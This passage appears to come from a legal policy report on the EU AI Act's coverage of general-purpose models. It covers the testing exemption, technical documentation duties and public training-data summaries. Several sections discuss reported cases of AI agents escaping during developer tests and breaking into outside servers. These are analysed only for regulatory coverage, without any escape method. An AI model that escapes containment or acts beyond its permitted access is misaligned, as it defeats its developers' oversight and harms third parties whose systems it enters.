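He prefers this to the simpler argument that a company places a model on the market whenever it uses the model in its own business. The Commission's guidelines give that argument some support, since they list use for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. But it would leave hardly any difference between placing on the market and putting into service. Pistillo also argues that leaving internal GPAI models outside the Act would be absurd, because an internal system built on a narrow model could fall under the Act, while one built on a more capable general model would not.

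The argument has two weak points. Step 2 works if engineers in Dublin use the coding agent, but if only staff in San Francisco do, nobody has put the system into service in the Union. The Act can also apply to a foreign company when a system's *output* is used in the EU, but that rule concerns systems and does not mention models. Step 3 rests on a recital, which EU courts can use to interpret a law's articles but not to override them.

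If the argument succeeds, a model reaches the market once staff in Dublin use it for ordinary work. Article 2(8) exempts only testing done before that point, so it would not cover later tests.

### The argument against coverage

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". The reasoning behind this position has four premises:

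1. Only providers have duties under Chapter V, and a company is the provider of a model only if it places the model on the market.
2. Placing on the market requires the company to supply the model for distribution or use in the EU.
3. A company that is testing a model has supplied it to nobody, and Article 2(8) excludes testing in any case.
4. The models in the incidents were in testing.

No duty therefore applied to these models when the incidents happened. In *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese commentary on unreleased models, Zhang Ying combines the definitions of model, provider and placing on the market and reaches much the same conclusion. Zhang regards this as a structural gap in a law designed around finished models. Scannell likewise told Euronews that the Act's drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during tests.

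A rule like this makes sense because it lets a university group or a start-up try out ideas without preparing a compliance file for each one, and the regulator does not have to follow every training run. The first two premises also follow closely from the Act's definitions.

The fourth premise is weaker, because a company can test a model that it already sells or that its staff already use every day. A model "in testing" may therefore already be on the market. The third premise has the same weakness, because Article 2(8) excludes only testing that comes before a model reaches the market.

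### Three arguments for coverage

**The duties apply throughout the model's lifecycle.** The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Article 55(1)(b) supports this by listing the *development* of a model among the sources of systemic risk that a provider must address. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that Recitals 114 and 115 call for measures along the entire lifecycle. Recital 114 also calls for providers to evaluate a model before first placing it on the market. The Commission's guidelines consider the lifecycle "to begin at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

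The Code of Practice has the same scope. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have committed to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The notification rule may also require a provider to tell the Commission about a model before training begins.

The lifecycle argument shows when a provider's duties apply, but it does not show that a company with an unsold model is a provider. Pistillo separates the question of what a provider must do before releasing a model the Act covers from the question of whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company.

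Articles 2(8) and 55 can be reconciled if the Act covers a model's earlier stages only once the model is released. The Commission could not act while a company was only testing a model. Once the company had placed it on the market, the Commission could examine whether the company had controlled the risks of its development. This reading gives both articles some effect, but it delays enforcement until after the dangerous period.

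The Commission's guidelines count all versions from one large pre-training run as a single model. If an earlier version is already on sale, a new version still being tested may therefore legally count as on sale too. In that case, Article 2(8) does not exempt the test.

If a company starts selling a model in the EU in March 2026, then fine-tunes the same base model in June for a hacking test and that version escapes, the duties applied to it under the guidelines' definition. If the escaped version came from a separate pre-training run that ended in May, it would be a new model, and the earlier sale would not make the duties apply to it.

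Where the facts fit, this is the strongest of the three arguments, because it does not require a broader reading of "placing on the market". But it relies on non-binding guidelines. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, applies the term to each individual product, not to a type of product. A company could cite this to argue that selling one version does not place another on the market. The argument can also help the company, since an early enough first sale would give every version the August 2027 deadline.

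An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The reasoning seems to be that the law can leave tests alone because they stay inside the company, which is no longer true when a test harms outsiders.

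This is sensible policy, but it has little basis in the Act's text. Article 3(65) includes effects on the EU market in its definition of *systemic risk*, but the definition of placing on the market depends on supply, not effects. A company whose model breaks into someone's servers has not supplied the model to the servers' owner in any ordinary sense, and Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that such an agent had been put into service.

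Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, raised a related point with Soares. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough for an AI company, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent the escape. To do that under the AI Act, regulators would have to judge how the company set up its test, but Article 2(8) excludes such testing from the Act.

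The comparison with a virus has the same problem. Biosafety rules require laboratories to contain a virus from the day they start working with it. The official's position would leave containment unregulated until it fails, and the company could then argue that it had no duty to contain the model when it designed the test.

### Three cases

Three hypothetical models illustrate the differences. Each escapes during a test and damages a company in the EU. The first is never sold or used outside the laboratory. The second goes on sale in the EU a month after the escape. The third is never sold, but the developer's staff use it for their daily work.

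| Argument | Never released | Released a month later | Used only by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product law starts at the market | No duties | Duties from the day of release | No duties |
| Duties follow the lifecycle | Fails, as there is no provider | Works, but only after release | Works if internal use counts as placing on the market |
| Earlier version already sold | Works if both come from one pre-training run | Same | Same |
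| Test touched real systems | Works only if an escape counts as supply | Same, until release | Same |

The clearest coverage gap is a model that is never released, unless it shares its pre-training run with one already on the market. The sentence in Recital 97 about systemic risk helps little, because a model used only for research before reaching the market is not a GPAI model. The result can be perverse, since a developer that abandons the model because of the escape never faces any duties, while one that releases it has to answer for its development.

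If the developer releases the model a month after the escape, everyone agrees that it has full duties from the day of release. It must then be able to show that it evaluated the model and assessed its risks, and it would be hard to leave the escape out of that assessment. The disagreement is about the month before release. Under the market argument, the Commission can do nothing during that month and can never penalise the escape itself. Under the lifecycle argument, it can penalise the escape, at least once the model is on sale. On the day of the escape, the developer therefore can't be sure whether it is breaking the law, because the answer depends on a release that it may still cancel.

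When only a company's staff use a model, the Act's reach depends on which staff use it and for what. If engineers in the EU use it to write software that the company sells, Pistillo's argument applies, and the company would avoid its duties only if both conditions for the internal-use exemption held. The first probably does not. If all the users are in California and the model only helps them with experiments, there may be no link to the EU until the model escapes. If so, a company could avoid the Act by keeping its strongest models away from its European offices.

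The Hugging Face incident could belong to more than one of these cases. OpenAI describes the model with the broadest role as internal-only, which rules out an ordinary sale but leaves open whether European staff used it and whether it shared a pre-training run with a model on the market. If so, these facts would support the Commission's position more strongly than the comparison with a virus. The Commission appears confident that the Act applied to the RubyGems incident, since it has stated that OpenAI should have reported it.

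Two US states address models before release more explicitly than the EU does. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models, as Pistillo notes. An Illinois law lists development among the activities that trigger its rules, according to Huxiu, although the main disclosure duties in both states begin with deployment. Adding a sentence on internal use and escapes to Article 2 would settle most of the European dispute, which non-binding guidelines cannot do.

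### What a withdrawal or recall could achieve

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that the Commission already has the legal powers it needs but that the AI Office lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. He told Soares that the Office can obtain access to models, run independent evaluations, require mitigation, and restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". As he describes them, the strongest measures, restriction and recall, apply only once a model is on the market. Gori sees no consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

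A withdrawal stops a product from being supplied, and a recall brings it back from the people who have it, so neither affects a model that has no customers. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw the version it sells because a test version had escaped, European customers would lose a product, while the test version could keep running on the company's servers in the United States. The order might still put pressure on the company, and an order restricting availability could keep the test version off the EU market later, but neither would make the next test safer.

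Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers restricting a model's access to the market one of the Act's strongest tools, but doubts that it stops the same problem from happening again. He says providers can reply that they have fixed the problem, or that they have shut the model down and now use another. He would prefer that regulators specify which safeguards they can demand, which might include limiting a model's internet access until the company has solved its safety problems. He also suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their commitments under the Code of Practice, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents.

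Such measures address the test itself, so they would achieve more than a recall. Independent evaluation would too, and Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, if a model has no link to the EU market, a company could contest an order for access or safeguards by arguing, as it could against a recall, that it is not yet the model's provider. The Commission's position is stronger if the company already sells a version from the same pre-training run. The Commission could then demand safeguards for the whole model, including the versions still in testing.

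## Technical documentation for regulators and downstream companies

A company that places a model on the EU market must keep a technical file for regulators and give a shorter set of information to the companies that build products on the model. The Act lists the minimum contents in Annexes XI and XII. No official has to approve either document before the model goes on sale, and the provider doesn't have to publish them.

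### What the provider must write down

The regulators' file follows *Annex XI*. It begins with a general description: the model's tasks, the kinds of AI system it can go into, its acceptable use policy, release date, distribution, architecture, number of parameters, inputs and outputs, and licence. The provider must then explain how it made the model. This part covers:

- the design of the model and its training, with the main choices, the reasons for them and what the model optimises for
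- the data for training, testing and validation, including its origin, amount, main characteristics and cleaning, and any methods for detecting unsuitable sources or bias
- the computing resources and time that training took
- the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

Providers in the upper tier must also describe in detail how they evaluated the model, including the results, the criteria and the method for finding its limitations. Where applicable, they must describe their adversarial testing, any later adaptation of the model, and how the software components fit together.

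Annex XII, the list for downstream providers, repeats most of the general description. It adds practical matters, such as how the model works with other software and the maximum size of its inputs and outputs. It requires information about the training data, but not about training compute, energy use or design choices.

Annexes XI and XII are meant to detail the documentation required by Article 53, but they are narrower than the article. Article 53, as reproduced by Better Regulation, requires every provider's documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation, whereas Annex XI mentions results only for models with systemic risk. The European Commission's text of the article also requires the information for downstream providers to give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, but Annex XII has no item for test results or known weaknesses.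 Both annexes are minimum lists, so a provider that covers every item can still fall short of the article.

### Who receives which item

The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines the two annexes into a single Model Documentation Form. Signatories commit to documenting every item listed in the form, though they need not use the form itself. Boxes beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Some items have a precise version for the AI Office and a rougher one for the others, as these entries from the *Model Documentation Form* show.

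| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training time | Days, and days of chip use | Range, such as 1–3 months | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Type, origin and cleaning of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
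| Scope of data and checks for bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training process and reasons for choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software for running the model | No | No | Yes |

Annex XII entitles downstream providers to the "number of parameters", but the ranges on the form are so wide that they may learn only that a model has between 100 and 500 billion. The model provider indicates the origin of the data by ticking boxes such as web crawling, user data or publicly available datasets.

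The energy figures are hard to compare because the EU has not yet set a method for measuring them. Each provider describes its own method, and a provider that lacks essential information from its cloud or hardware supplier can write "N/A" for training energy. The Commission has consulted companies on how to measure energy use in training and operation, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, and may create an energy and emissions label for AI.

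### Kept by the provider, handed over on request

The provider keeps the technical documentation and gives the AI Office only the parts the Office requests. Under the European Commission's Code, each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items strictly necessary for the Office's tasks at the time. The Office sets the deadline in the request. A national authority that needs something from the documentation requests it through the Office.

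Downstream providers should receive their part of the documentation without asking. If they need more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, a signatory to the transparency chapter must answer within a reasonable time and at most 14 days after the request, "save for exceptional circumstances". The Act has no such deadline, so customers of non-signatories such as Meta and xAI cannot rely on the 14-day limit.

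Signatories must update the documentation when relevant facts change and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model was placed on the market. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal. If a company sells a model from 2026 to 2032, it can discard the old versions in 2036, but under the draft it would have had to keep them until 2042. Because the Commission treats all releases from one pre-training run as one model, the company may be able to delete the earlier documentation for a 2030 release after only six years.

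As is usual in EU product law, the provider writes the technical file and keeps it ready for inspection. Officials can then concentrate on suspicious cases, and companies can release improved AI models without waiting for a permit. But the AI Office does not know whether a file exists until it requests it. A company that released a model in March could write most of the documentation after a request in October. The form records the date of the last update, but the company fills in that date itself.

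The main exception is safety reports on upper-tier models. Signatories commit to creating these before release and notifying the AI Office of them, according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial edition of the full Code.

### Providers outside the EU

Most of the largest model companies are American or Chinese, and the AI Office cannot easily enforce a request in California or Hangzhou. Article 54 therefore requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it, by written mandate, before placing a model on the market. The representative may be a law firm, a specialised service company or the provider's own European subsidiary. Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk tier do not need one.

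The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the Annex XI file and met its other duties. It must keep a copy of the file available to the authorities for ten years after the model reaches the market, supply it on a reasoned request, and cooperate in any action they take. The AI Office can address the representative in addition to or instead of the provider.

Article 54 also requires the representative to end its mandate if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, and to tell the AI Office why immediately. This unusual duty could give the AI Office early warning of breaches, but the provider chooses and pays the representative. The representative can see that a file has a section on bias but will often have no means of checking it. A representative that is a subsidiary of the provider is even less likely to report it. Having a representative more reliably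 ensures that someone in the EU holds a copy of the file and has to respond to enquiries.

### Confidentiality

A complete file may contain details valuable to competitors, such as the mix of training data or the reasons for design choices. Article 78 requires the authorities that receive such information to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it against cyberattack, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Confidentiality has exceptions, for instance where disclosure is necessary for enforcing the Act or for criminal proceedings.

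Article 53 makes the information for downstream providers subject to trade secret protection, so a model company may withhold details from them on that ground. It attaches no such condition to the documentation for regulators. The AI Office can see trade secrets because the law requires it to keep them confidential.

Everyone else can see only what companies choose to publish and the summary of training content that Article 53 requires them to make public. The Code only encourages signatories to consider whether they can release parts of the documentation. A researcher who suspects that a company has understated its compute cannot read the relevant documentation. The AI Office can, but it may not know there is a reason to look. The duty to delete also makes it harder for the Office to build an archive and compare a company's claims over the years.

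### A recruitment tool built on someone else's model

Suppose a ten-person firm uses a large company's model to build the recruitment tool from the first chapter, and the company has signed the Code. The form gives the firm the model's name and versions, its licence and permitted uses, how to connect to it, and how much text it can process at once. The firm also learns that the model is, say, a transformer (the usual design for language models) with 100 to 500 billion parameters, and that the data came partly from web crawling. It might also learn that the company filtered out advertisements when cleaning the data.

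The tool is a high-risk system, so the firm will have its own duties from 2 December 2027. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) uses a similar firm as an example and lists risk management, technical documentation, accuracy and human oversight among these duties. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines where such firms may need help from suppliers, including with data governance and monitoring after sale. The form covers some of these needs better than others.

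| What the firm must do | What the form gives it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce risks | Intended or prohibited uses, suitable kinds of system | Known failures, results of safety tests |
| Check data for bias | Type, origin and cleaning of data | Languages and countries covered, the supplier's own bias checks |
| Show accuracy and robustness | Architecture, input and output limits | Test results, including results for different groups of people |
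| Write its own technical file | Version names, licence, required software | The main design choices and the reasons for them |
| Monitor the tool after sale | Names and release dates of versions | Advance notice of changes, faults that other customers have found |

The firm can fill some of the gaps itself by submitting pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name and checking whether the tool ranks them differently. For a recruitment tool, this is more useful than the model's score on a general benchmark. But if women's CVs rank lower, the firm can't tell from this test whether the cause is the model or the firm's own instructions, and the result may no longer hold after the supplier updates the model.

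Data governance is harder because it is unclear which data the recruitment firm must check. Article 10 sets quality criteria for the training data of high-risk systems, but applies them only to the test data if a system is developed without training a model. The firm did not train the model its tool depends on; somebody else did. If only the test data counts, the firm can comply by assembling a good set of CVs, but if the model's training data counts too, it must vouch for data that it has never seen and that its supplier has described by ticking a few boxes.

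Teichmann is more optimistic about this flow of information. He compares the Act's documentation with model cards, in which developers publish a model's test scores, risks and failures, and concludes that the Act "ensures that integrators receive the information needed". But Annex XII does not require what model cards contain, so this conclusion is wrong. He also writes that Article 53 makes model providers document "foreseeable unintended outcomes". That phrase comes from Annex IV, which governs the technical file for a high-risk system, so the ten-person firm must set out what might go wrong.

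The Act lets small companies use a simplified form for the Annex IV file, which will save them work, but they will still need the missing facts.

### The supplier's duty to help

The firm can also rely on Article 25(4). The amended text, given in the European Commission's *Article 25*, requires the maker of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an "AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" for it to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the maker needs in order to comply fully with the Act.

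The words "AI model" are new. The earlier wording, preserved in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*, named only systems, tools, services, components and processes, so model companies could argue that they were not covered. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the change among several that no EU institution had proposed before the final negotiations.

The Omnibus also made breaches punishable (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Eduverse, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*). The duty binds both parties, so a regulator could also fine the recruitment firm for failing to get an agreement from a supplier thousands of times its size. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover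 of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

The agreement required by Article 25 improves on Annex XII because it must cover what the downstream firm needs for full compliance. But Article 25 applies to recruitment tools only from December 2027, and it leaves the content of the agreement to the parties, one of which will usually be offering standard terms on a website. The AI Office may publish model contract terms but does not have to, and nobody would have to use them.

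Article 25(2) is more specific, requiring the original provider to share adequate technical documentation and "known limitations and failure modes", and to give access for testing. But it applies when someone turns an existing AI *system* into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general chatbot to rank job applicants. A firm that builds directly on a model has no equivalent list of entitlements. The chatbot's provider can also avoid the duty with a single sentence in its terms of use clearly specifying that the system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

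Sometimes the firm has no contract with the model company. Schnurr describes firms that get a model through a cloud service, or build on a product such as Microsoft's Copilot that runs on another company's model. The intermediary can sign an agreement but may not have the information the firm needs. An AI agent may also call a search engine while it is running, and the search company may not know that its search engine has become part of a high-risk system.

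Article 25(4) requires suppliers to have a written agreement with anyone who builds a high-risk system using their products. It exempts free and open-source tools, but expressly not general-purpose models. The developer of a free and open-source model below the upper tier therefore needs an agreement with everyone who builds a high-risk system on it, even though the developer probably doesn't know who they are and has no duty to prepare the Annex XII information. Standard terms attached to the licence might satisfy the rule, but a developer could promise very little in them.

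Schnurr warns that suppliers may stop supplying high-risk uses if they find the duties vague or excessive, which would be especially harmful in fields such as medicine. He also wants to prevent the rules for high-risk systems from becoming general requirements for every supplier of an ordinary digital service. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies with a stake in these rules, including Apple and Microsoft, though it declares its independence from them. His warning that suppliers may withdraw is plausible, since a large model company may earn little from a recruitment start-up and can avoid legal risk by banning the use of its model in recruitment.

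Oddly, Article 25(5) protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4, which provides for the written agreement. Schnurr relies instead on Recital 88 to protect trade secrets under that paragraph. A supplier will claim this protection, and the recruitment firm is in no position to challenge the claim in court.

### Does documentation amount to oversight?

Documentation is meant to let a regulator supervise a company by reading what the company has written about its model. This only works if the documentation is accurate, current and specific enough to check, and if someone with the right expertise reads it.

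The documentation may be inaccurate, because providers write it themselves and no outside auditor signs it. Providers that give the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. A fine deters a company only if it expects to be caught, so the AI Office needs ways to detect false entries.

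Numbers in the form can be checked against each other. The model in the earlier example, with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, just above the threshold for the upper tier. If the provider reported 6 × 10^24, that figure would be inconsistent with the parameters and data it had entered, by more than the 30% error that the Commission allows. The entry for chip use is a weaker check because it depends on how fast the chips ran. Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed would need about 280,000 chip-days for this training run, but a provider that reported half the compute could say that its chips had run at a quarter of their peak speed.

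National authorities have only ranges and rounded figures, so they can check only roughly whether a company's entries are consistent with each other. A company that wanted to deceive the AI Office could make all its entries agree.

Descriptions in words are harder to test. The form recommends 20 words for the architecture, 200 for methods of dealing with bias and 400 for the training process. A provider can truthfully write in 200 words that it filters its data for harmful stereotypes and measures the outcome, without saying which stereotypes, how, or with what success. The AI Office can go beyond the form, since Article 91 allows it to demand further information and the Act also gives it access to the model itself. Testing the model is the best way to check a claim about its behaviour, but it can't confirm how much energy the training used or whether the provider had the right to use a dataset.

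The Code requires updates for "relevant changes" but sets no deadline, and the provider judges what is relevant. An online model can behave differently from one month to the next under the same name. Because signatories keep old versions of the file, the Office can later establish what a company had recorded at a given time. This is more useful for investigating past conduct than for helping a customer whose product has suddenly changed.

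The most serious weakness is that nobody has to read the documentation. The AI Office has a small staff with many other tasks, and it may request only what it needs for a particular purpose. It starts without the documentation or any outside reports to check it against. A tax office, by contrast, can audit few returns and still collect most of the tax because it receives every return and checks it against reports from employers and banks.

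For this reason, the documentation is more useful during an investigation than for deciding where to start one. Automatic filing at release would help the Office choose its targets, but it would also create a large store of trade secrets that would attract hackers. An easier improvement would be to add fields for test results and known limitations to the Code's form and mark them for downstream providers as well. Article 53 already requires the regulators' file to contain the test results, and the recruitment firm needs them most.

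## The public summary of training data and the copyright policy

The only document that the Act requires every model provider to publish is a summary of the content used for training. Article 53(1)(d) requires it to be "sufficiently detailed" and to follow a template from the AI Office. Under Recital 107, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but it should also be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". These aims conflict because copyright protects particular works, which a general overview does not name.

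Providers must publish the summary by the day the model reaches the EU market, both on their website and wherever else they distribute the model. Open-source providers are not exempt. Providers of older models have until August 2027 and may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot reconstruct the information. If a provider later trains the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

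### What the template asks for

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives the languages, the latest date of collection and the amount of data. Providers state the amount by ticking one of three bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one dataset in it can be 10,000 times the size of another. The second part lists the sources and requires more detail for some types of source than for others. The third covers opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

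| Source | What the provider must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, general description of the others | Names of the smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has licences, and for which media | The licensors and the works |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones already publicly known, general description of the others | Names that are not public |
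| Websites it crawled | Crawlers and their behaviour, dates, types of site, top 10% of domains | Other domains, individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used any, from which services, which media | Amounts, personal details |
| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that generated it, if on the market, and information about any others | Amounts |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same medium that the provider used. A provider that takes its text in equal parts from 40 public datasets, at 2.5% each, therefore has no large datasets and does not have to name any of the 40.

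The domain list is the most useful item for website owners. Providers rank the domains by how much content they took from each and list the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large company and a start-up each scraped the same two million domains, the large company would list 200,000 and the start-up 1,000. The scope of this requirement confused companies when the template came out, according to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. A large company's list would probably include a national newspaper but not a novelist's personal website, and it would not show which of the newspaper's articles the company used.

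The list also omits websites whose content the provider obtained from someone else's collection. Common Crawl, a non-profit, regularly copies a large part of the web and lets anyone download the result. These copies count as a public dataset under the template, so a provider names Common Crawl but does not have to list the domains in it. Providers also do not have to report material that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from it.

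The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain not listed in the public summary.

### The copyright policy and the opt-out

Article 53(1)(c) requires each provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but does not require the provider to publish it. Training a model involves copying works, which normally needs the rightsholder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to works to copy them without permission for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Rightsholders can opt out by reserving their rights, which they should do in machine-readable form for works published online. A company then needs a licence to mine the reserved works. The provider's policy must in particular ensure that it finds and respects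 these reservations, wherever the training takes place, according to Recital 106.

Websites usually opt out through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site they may visit. This works well for a newspaper with its own site, but a photographer whose pictures appear on a client's site cannot edit that site's robots.txt.

The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice makes the duty more specific. Signatories commit to:

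- set out their policy in a single document and make someone responsible for it
- respect paywalls and other technical barriers when crawling, and avoid sites that European courts or authorities consider persistent, commercial-scale infringers
- obey robots.txt, as well as other machine-readable opt-outs that standards bodies have adopted or that are state of the art and in wide use
- take proportionate technical measures to stop models from reproducing training material unlawfully, and prohibit infringing uses in their terms
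- give rightsholders a contact point and deal with their complaints.

The commitments on crawling apply to crawlers that signatories run or have others run for them. They do not cover ready-made datasets such as Common Crawl, although the duty in the Act still applies when signatories use those datasets.

It is also unclear which opt-outs other than robots.txt a provider must obey. In *Copyright & AI*, written for a technology industry project, Wham (2026) opposes the Commission mandating mechanisms that the industry considers ineffective, and prefers international standards. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as balanced but concedes that it needs standardised signals and clear criteria for a valid reservation of rights. Until there is a standard, the uncertainty mostly hurts rightsholders, because crawlers may not recognise the signals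 they use in good faith.

### Two summaries compared

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, a day before the model reached the EU market. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. Its first version is dated 2 July 2026, at least seven months after Google placed Gemini 3 Pro on the market. Both companies name an Irish subsidiary as the provider, so neither needs an authorised representative.

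| Item | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The model and its later releases | At least eight models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, without the version | No names, only sectors such as education and law |
| Private datasets not publicly known | "A diverse set of domains and contexts" | Educational materials, scientific reasoning, mathematics |
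| Crawlers | GPTBot | Link to a list of Google's crawlers |
| Period of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 | Only the model's knowledge cut-off, January 2025 |
| Domains crawled | Categories, such as patent repositories and government resources | Sectors, such as education and research |
| User data | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings | Google products, such as chats in Gemini Apps |
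| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models | From Gemini 3 models and possibly unnamed internal ones |
| Opt-outs | robots.txt rules for GPTBot | robots.txt and Google-Extended, a control over AI uses |

Neither company names any domain that it crawled. The template requires a list of names and gives "example.com" as the format. Describing categories of website does not satisfy that requirement, even though the companies might point out that the Commission asks in its notice for the domains in "summarised narrative form".

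OpenAI's summary is the more informative of the two, but parts of it are odd. The crawling period starts in 2013, two years before the company was founded, so at least some of this material must have come from a source other than its own crawler. OpenAI answered the question about licensing agreements with rightsholders by adding a third box, "Other", and describing "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. It says it filters out pirate sites using a list from the US Trade Representative, whereas the Code refers to findings by European courts and authorities. OpenAI says it also applies opt-outs to public web datasets, which goes beyond the Code's commitments on crawling.

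Smaller developers have filled in the template more fully. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, as an example for others to follow. It completes every field and marks the ones that do not apply. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model built on one of Mistral's, mentions sources as specific as Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, but refers readers to research papers for details of its public datasets. The image company Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, about which the template requires little detail, so its summary could be short and still score well.

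### How many providers have published one

By December 2025, four months after the duty to publish a training data summary took effect, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only brief descriptions of the training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries, all from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that was not labelled as a summary. They had started with six leading companies and found no summaries from any of them. They used search engines and AI search tools, then checked model repositories, legal pages and technical reports.

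The number of published summaries rose sharply as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, days before the AI Office could impose fines. On 7 August, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 summaries and 20 models that apparently lacked a required one. Its later running count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 missing ones. The Lab also reports there that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

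These figures do not give a compliance rate of 80 out of 126, because one summary can cover a whole family of models, and the 80 include summaries not due until 2027 for older models such as Microsoft's Phi-2. Some of the 46 models may also be covered by a summary under another name. For example, the Lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it could not tell whether Sol needed its own. That depends partly on whether the two models share a pre-training run, which outsiders do not know.

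The increase did at least reach companies that had kept their distance from the Code, since Meta, xAI and DeepSeek have all published summaries.

The summaries' quality is lower than their number suggests. The researchers ask up to 242 questions about each summary, weight them by importance and grade the summary for transparency and usefulness. Apertus has an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. A low grade does not prove a breach of the Act, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and count optional fields as mandatory. But some of the defects are breaches on any reading. In August, AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, and that some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. Website owners cannot block a specific crawler without knowing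 its name.

AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* adds that Google's summary for the Gemma 4 model hardly differs from its summary for Gemini 3 Pro. Either the two models had very similar training data or the summaries are too general to show the difference.

### The dispute over detail

Open Future, a European research and advocacy group, had proposed its own template, with precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the group recognises its categories in the Commission's version but complains that broad ranges have replaced the figures. Rightsholders make the more basic objection that even a complete summary does not tell them whether a company used their work.

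A regional newspaper that wants to know whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on its articles can check its server logs for GPTBot and search Common Crawl's public index for its domain. But OpenAI's public summary does not specify which versions of Common Crawl the company used, or whether the newspaper's pages remained after filtering. The newspaper can therefore only suspect that its articles were used, which may not be enough to sue.

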